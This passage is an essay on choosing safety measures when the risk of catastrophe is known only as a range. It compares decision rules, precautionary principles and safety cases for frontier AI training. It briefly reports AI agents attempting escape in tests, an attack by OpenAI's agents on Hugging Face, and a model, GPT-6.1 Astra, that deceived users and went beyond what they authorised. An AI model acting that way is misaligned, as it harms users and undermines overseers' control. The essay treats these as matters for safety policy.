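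Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work. They also recommend testing a model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. For example, if a model of AI catastrophe implies that agents will try to escape in one test out of a hundred, and testers find that the true rate is one in five, the assessor learns that something in her model is wrong before she uses it to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

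The argument for correcting the figures in safety reports might itself be flawed, as its proponents point out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and that people should accept the figures unchanged. The remaining 10% chance that the correction is right would still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

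## Choosing a response when the probability is only a range

A government is considering a safety measure that costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The government's advisers have estimated the risk as well as they can, allowing for their own mistakes, but can only say that it is between 0.1% and 10%.

If the risk is 10%, the expected loss without the measure is 100. With the measure, the expected total is 51, made up of a loss of 50 and the measure's cost of 1. If the risk is only 0.1%, the expected total is 1 without the measure and 1.5 with it. The measure lowers the expected total if the risk is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk of losing 1,000 saves exactly 1, which equals the measure's cost. The advisers therefore need to know only whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, not whether it is 2% or 8%.

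That line moves with the cost of the measure. If the measure cost 5, it would be worth taking only above 1%. If it cost 60, it would never be worth taking, since it would save only 50 even at the top of the range. The line also moves with the size of the loss. If the loss were more than 2,000, the measure would be worth taking anywhere in the range. The figure of 1,000 stands in for a loss that nobody can measure, and people who disagree about the value of future generations will disagree about it. Someone who thinks the loss would be far greater than 2,000 doesn't need a better probability estimate to make this decision.

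### Four rules for acting on a range

Suppose the advisers still can't tell whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Philosophers call a range like theirs an imprecise probability and have proposed several rules for acting on one.

The most familiar approach is to pick a single best estimate and maximise expected value. The advisers might pick 1%, which is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. The expected total is then 10 without the measure and 6 with it, so they would recommend the measure. The ordinary midpoint, about 5%, favours it more strongly, but an adviser whose best estimate was 0.15% would oppose it. This rule always gives an answer, though the evidence may not support one estimate over another.

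A cautious government could compare the worst expected totals instead. These are 100 without the measure and 51 with it, both at a risk of 10%, so the government would take the measure.

A government could also try to avoid regret, meaning the difference between the expected total of the option it chose and that of the best option available. If it takes the measure and the risk is 0.1%, it spends 1 to save 0.5, and its regret is 0.5. If it does nothing and the risk is 10%, its regret is 49. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret will therefore take the measure.

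The fourth rule, called maximality, permits any option unless another option is better at every probability in the range. Doing nothing is better below 0.2% and taking the measure is better above 0.2%, so the government may do either. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range to 0.3%, the government would have to take the measure.

Maximality reflects how little the advisers know, but it can permit people to turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an example in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). A woman is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. In the first, she loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. In the second, she wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But if she thinks the probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, either bet might have a negative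 expected value, so maximality permits her to refuse both when she considers them separately. A government that considers safety measures one at a time could make the same mistake with two measures whose drawbacks cancel out.

### When the measure might cause the catastrophe

Safety measures can backfire. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to develop vaccines might leak one, and rules that slow down careful AI developers might let careless ones overtake them. Suppose the measure still halves the original risk but adds a new risk of between 0% and 6%. The advisers don't know how the two risks are related, so they allow for every combination of the two.

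In the worst case, the original risk is 10% and the added risk is 6%. The measure then leaves a risk of about 11% (5% + 6%), and the expected total is 111, compared with 100 for doing nothing. A government that compares worst-case expected totals will now reject the measure.

A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret as small as it can will also reject the measure. It would regret the measure most if the original risk was only 0.1% and the added risk was 6%. The expected total would then be 61.5 with the measure and 1 without it, a regret of 60.5. The largest possible regret from doing nothing is still 49.

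In this table, the first figure in each pair is for taking the measure and the second is for doing nothing.

| Rule | No side effects | Measure adds a risk of 0% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a best estimate of 1% | Take it (6, 10) | Take it if the best estimate of the added risk is below 0.4% |
| Best worst-case expectation | Take it (51, 100) | Reject it (111, 100) |
| Least maximum regret | Take it (0.5, 49) | Reject it (60.5, 49) |
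| Maximality | Either | Either |

The two cautious rules' rejections of the measure depend heavily on the ends of the ranges. If the added risk could be no higher than 4.8%, both rules would favour the measure again. They would also favour it if the added risk could reach 6% but the original risk could be as high as 13%. The most extreme figures often have the least evidence behind them. An adviser may have written down 6% simply because it sounded like a safe upper limit.

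The advisers should also ask whether the two risks rise and fall together. For example, both may depend on how quickly AI improves, with the added risk always six-tenths of the original. The added risk still ranges up to 6%, but the measure leaves the total risk a tenth higher than before, whatever the original risk was, so it fails all four rules. Knowing how the risks are connected can be more useful than narrowing either range.

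When the measure could only reduce the risk, a loss of more than 2,000 was enough to justify it. If the measure might increase the risk, a larger loss no longer helps in deciding whether to adopt it. A larger loss makes it more serious to adopt a measure that increases the risk or to reject one that reduces it, but it isn't evidence of which effect is more likely.

### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaves out the cost of the measure. If the catastrophe in the example is existential and the measure has no side effects, someone who follows maxipok can take the measure without estimating the risk, because halving the risk is an improvement anywhere in the range. If the measure adds a risk of its own, it is an improvement only when the added risk is less than half the original one, so the advisers need to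 compare two uncertain risks.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. He means it for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and thinks it is mainly useful for setting priorities. Unrestricted altruism is scarce, he argues, so people should not waste it on projects that do little good. Cost therefore still matters indirectly, since money spent on reducing a risk from 2% to 1.99% might have reduced it to 1.9% if spent differently.

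Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can eliminate existential risk. For example, a collapse of empty space might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst outcome of every action is therefore extinction, so someone following maximin should choose whatever is best if extinction is coming. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, a conclusion he finds implausible.

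The government's measure has the same problem. If the government takes it and the catastrophe happens anyway, the total loss is 1,001. If the government does nothing, the worst possible loss is 1,000. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, even if the measure would reduce a 10% risk almost to zero. The cautious rule in the table avoids this problem because it compares worst expected losses, which depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

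### Precautionary principles

Some philosophers think maximin is reasonable in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, takes his conditions largely from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
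3. The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition excludes the hostile alien fleet. Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets all four.

For existential risks, the second condition is easier to meet when a measure requires only a small sacrifice. Few people would mind giving up 1 to protect 1,000, but many would mind losing the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring, so a permanent halt to AI development is much harder to defend on these grounds. The cautious option is also supposed to guarantee a tolerable minimum, which halving a risk does not do. Gardiner's principle works best when one option reliably prevents the disaster, and few measures against existential risks do that.

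Stronger precautionary principles tell governments to avoid any action that might cause serious harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that such a principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator that delays a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects, but people the drug would have saved may die. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only some of the risks. The principle would forbid both taking and refusing the measure that adds a risk of up to 6%, because either choice might lead to the catastrophe.

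Sunstein still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign, provided that governments consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. This is close to Gardiner's position. Neither position can guide the choice when taking the precaution or not taking it could equally end in disaster.

A government could instead take precautions only when the probability passes a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes a difficulty with this in the debate about whether AI systems might be able to suffer. Some philosophers want cheap protections for any system with a significant probability of being sentient. But the estimates have such wide margins of error that nobody can confidently say which side of the threshold a system is on. Others propose not building any system whose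 sentience is uncertain. This fails for a similar reason, because people disagree about which systems are uncertain. For example, only some people confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models.

McClelland looks for an easier question. To suffer, a system must be conscious and must have states that would feel good or bad to a conscious being. He thinks research can make progress on the second requirement even if the first remains unresolved. Similarly, a biologist can rule out colour experiences in sharks without knowing whether sharks are conscious, because their eyes cannot distinguish colours. An assessor of existential risk can sometimes take the same approach. She may have no idea how likely people are to lose control of AI permanently, but if tests show that a proposed monitoring system misses nearly every escape attempt, she knows it is not worth buying.

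### Robust decision-making

The advisers have so far treated the measure as fixed, but they could redesign it. Robust decision-making, a method that Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, is attractive mainly because it helps them do this. Analysts start with a proposed strategy instead of a prediction, and use a computer to test the strategy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. Finally, they show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs.

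Suppose the government accepts any expected total up to 75. Doing nothing fails this test if the original risk is above 7.5%. The measure with side effects does well if its added risk is small, but it fails if the added risk is 6% and the original risk is above 2.8%. To limit the added risk, the advisers design a slower version with a trial period and an independent team that can stop it. This version costs 3 and removes only 40% of the original risk, but it adds at most 1%. In the worst case, its expected total is 73 (3 + 60 + 10), so it is acceptable in every future the advisers considered.

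Both cautious rules also favour the redesigned version. Its worst expected total is 73, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 111 for the original measure, and its largest possible regret is 22, compared with 49 and 60.5. The original measure would still have been the better choice if it turned out to have no side effects.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends heavily on how developers train their systems and whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. A wide probability range may therefore reflect uncertainty about what people will do as well as about the technology. Amodei has an obvious interest in the view that a careful company can build AI safely, but the point holds for anyone who can change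 a measure before adopting it.

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that does well enough in a wide range of futures. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defend it as a reasonable response to deep uncertainty but take two objections seriously.

The first problem is that the method may bring probabilities back in unnoticed. The share of tested futures in which a strategy fails depends on which futures the analyst chose. If she spaces her test values evenly between 0.1% and 10%, doing nothing fails in about a quarter of them. If she makes each value a fixed multiple of the one before, it fails in about 6%. Neither figure is the probability of failure, and she can avoid treating it as one by reporting the conditions in which a strategy fails rather than the share of futures in which it does.

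The second objection is that people should not settle for an acceptable option when a better one is available. Part of Mogensen and Thorstad's answer draws on the theory of voting. They compare each plausible model of the world to a voter, so an option that is acceptable on nearly all the models is like a candidate nearly everyone can tolerate. A committee that can't agree on the best candidate might sensibly choose that one. But the analogy doesn't show where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The advisers drew it at 75, but at 70 none of the three options would have passed in every future.

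### Whether governments may act on such numbers

Even if the advisers agree on a rule, a government may not be entitled to impose the result on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A minister who relies on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster must be able to explain it to the minister. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give such an explanation for the existential risk from AI. Their objection is strongest when a few people bear most of the burden, and it does not extend to private companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

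They also worry that a small probability estimate could lead to drastic action. To most people, 1% and 0.01% both sound low. But with billions of lives at stake, a government that accepted the 1% and calculated the expected loss might conclude that it should stop AI development altogether, even if the 1% was only a guess.

A government can meet the objection by choosing measures whose justification doesn't depend on the disputed probability. Suppose its original measure, which has no side effects, also prevents ordinary security breaches. If that benefit exceeds 0.5, the measure is worth taking at any probability between 0.1% and 10%. If it exceeds 1, the measure is worth taking even if there is no existential risk, which is the standard Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

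Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is demanding. A measure that cost 1 and had ordinary benefits worth 0.9 would fail it, although the remaining cost of 0.1 would be justified if the existential risk was above 0.02%. Rejecting the measure because of its cost makes sense only for someone who believes the risk is lower than 0.02%. They can hardly claim to know this, because the uncertainty they stress is also a reason to be less confident in doing nothing.

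Opponents of restrictions could argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That is a good principle when people are risking only their own lives or money. It is less convincing when a company's experiment might kill people who have no say in it, because those people can also demand a justification. A government that permits the experiment has decided, in effect, that the risk to them is acceptable.

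The objection succeeds against some policies. A minister would need more than a forecaster's best guess to ban a whole field of research, and the public could reasonably reject such a guess. To justify a cheap measure, she would only have to defend the claim that the risk is above a fairly low threshold, which she could do by citing evidence such as the Hugging Face attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond more quickly to new evidence, which is a reason to write rules that officials can tighten or repeal as they learn more.

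### Not knowing whether a measure helps or harms

A more sweeping objection is that people may have no idea whether their efforts make the future better or worse. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two forms of this problem. Someone who helps a stranger across the road can ignore the distant effects, because there is no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. But giving money to prevent malaria saves lives, and it may also affect population growth, the economy and politics for generations. There are real arguments that some of these effects would be good and others bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this second form complex cluelessness, in which the unknown effects do not simply cancel out.

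*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2021) applies the maximality rule to donors who represent this uncertainty with a range of probabilities. The rule may permit them to choose either a charity that distributes mosquito nets or one that grants wishes to seriously ill children, although most people who try to do as much good as possible think the first is clearly better. This is because, if the long-term effects matter most and are this hard to predict, the first charity may not be better at every probability in the range.

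The same argument applies to efforts to reduce existential risk. Research that makes AI systems more obedient might prevent a disaster, but it might also make them more profitable and speed up a race to build dangerous ones. A public warning about engineered viruses might lead to better safeguards or give a terrorist the idea. Such efforts correspond to the measure in the worked example that halves one risk and adds another.

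Several replies are available, and they work best in combination.

Someone could deny that people should have ranges of probability. If an assessor must always have a single credence, her best guess about a measure's long-term effects will nearly always lean one way or the other, and she should follow it. This removes the paralysis, but the best guess still feels arbitrary because a small change in her mood might reverse it.

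A second reply is that cluelessness does not support inaction. Doing nothing also has enormous effects that are hard to foresee, so someone who is clueless about the effects of a safety programme is equally clueless about the effects of not having one. This is true, but it shows only that going ahead is permissible, and a minister asking the public for money would want a stronger reason.

Thorstad and Mogensen offer a third approach in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020). They distinguish which option is best from how it is sensible to decide. People with limited time and information can often reasonably use simple procedures that leave out some or all of the long-term effects, just as a good doctor may follow a short checklist instead of considering everything she knows. This seems right for everyday choices, but it is harder to apply to existential risk, where the long-term effects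 are the main reason for acting.

The most useful reply is to find out more about the particular measure, because people are more clueless about some things than others. Suppose new evidence showed that the original risk was at least 1%, and a trial showed that the measure added less than 0.4%. The measure would then be better than doing nothing throughout the range, and even the maximality rule would require it. Such evidence is easier to get for specific measures, such as stronger isolation for AI systems under test, than for attempts to change the whole direction of a technology. Some doubt about effects in the very distant future will remain in either case. But if an assessor can't describe how better isolation would make extinction more likely a thousand years from now, Hansson's test of alternative effects allows her to set that possibility aside.

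### Asking developers to show that training is safe

Governments and companies already have to choose a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm arrives. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

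Decision-makers can act before the evidence is complete by deciding in advance who has to produce it. Many industries do this with safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured and defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies should likewise be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

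OpenAI extended the idea to training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

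A safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice if they try, and that staff will stop the run in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as the results of a test in which experts tried to break out. If any claim lacked evidence, the developer would have to delay the run.

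Applying this rule doesn't require an estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe. The rule determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for a novel system. A bill that Anthropic pitched to American lawmakers in October 2026 would set the opposite default. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose that after months of testing, experts still can't agree on whether a system is dangerous. Anthropic's bill would let the company release it because nobody had established the danger, whereas a safety-case rule for releases would make the company hold it back because its safety hadn't been established either.

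A safety-case rule still relies partly on probability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable. The smaller claims may also need figures, such as the share of escape attempts that a monitor misses, but testers can measure those.

The rule also depends on the people who apply it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If each of three managers had a 70% chance of approving a flawed case, and they judged independently, there would be a 34% chance that all three approved it. But they work for the same company and are under the same pressure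 to keep up with its competitors, so the real figure could be much closer to 70%. The managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which may help.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

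A safety case can also be convincing even if nobody understands the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood what they were building. They think this is no longer reliable, since companies are in a hurry and AI can now generate documents that look coherent. They would require the decision-maker to show that she can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the argument for safety, and predict what would happen if conditions changed.

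Barrett and colleagues were able to apply their method both to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI system to write its software and to the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. When uncertainty is low, the evidence can be direct measurements of a system, but for something like superintelligence it may consist mostly of theoretical arguments, which also need support. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but had not yet given them to any real decision-makers. They also suggest that if people find they cannot understand a highly advanced system, that is worth knowing. Under a safety-case rule, it would be a reason not to proceed.

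### Developments since September 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training in September. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing its guidelines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By 18 November the company said it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development, and that these requirements slow releases. The company had already decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users more often than the previous model did and sometimes went beyond what they had authorised.

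Outsiders have so far had to take much of this on trust. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was not sure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if the company really carried it out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that risks now appear during development, before release. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI wants to help develop best practice, not impose requirements. A company can therefore still drop a voluntary safety case that it finds inconvenient.

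On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for something firmer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei's essay of the same day proposes a law with a similar requirement. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants to stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. This would put much more of the burden on developers than the power to block releases that Anthropic proposed in October.

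Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build its successor. Like the redesigned measure in the worked example, this delay would cause limited losses, and a government could shorten or lengthen it after seeing the results. Anthropic itself delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Some politicians think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. In the worked example's terms, Casar thinks a ban would remove most of the original risk, while Amodei thinks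 it would add a large new one. Both can make their case without an exact probability of catastrophe, but they need evidence about what other countries would do if the United States stopped.
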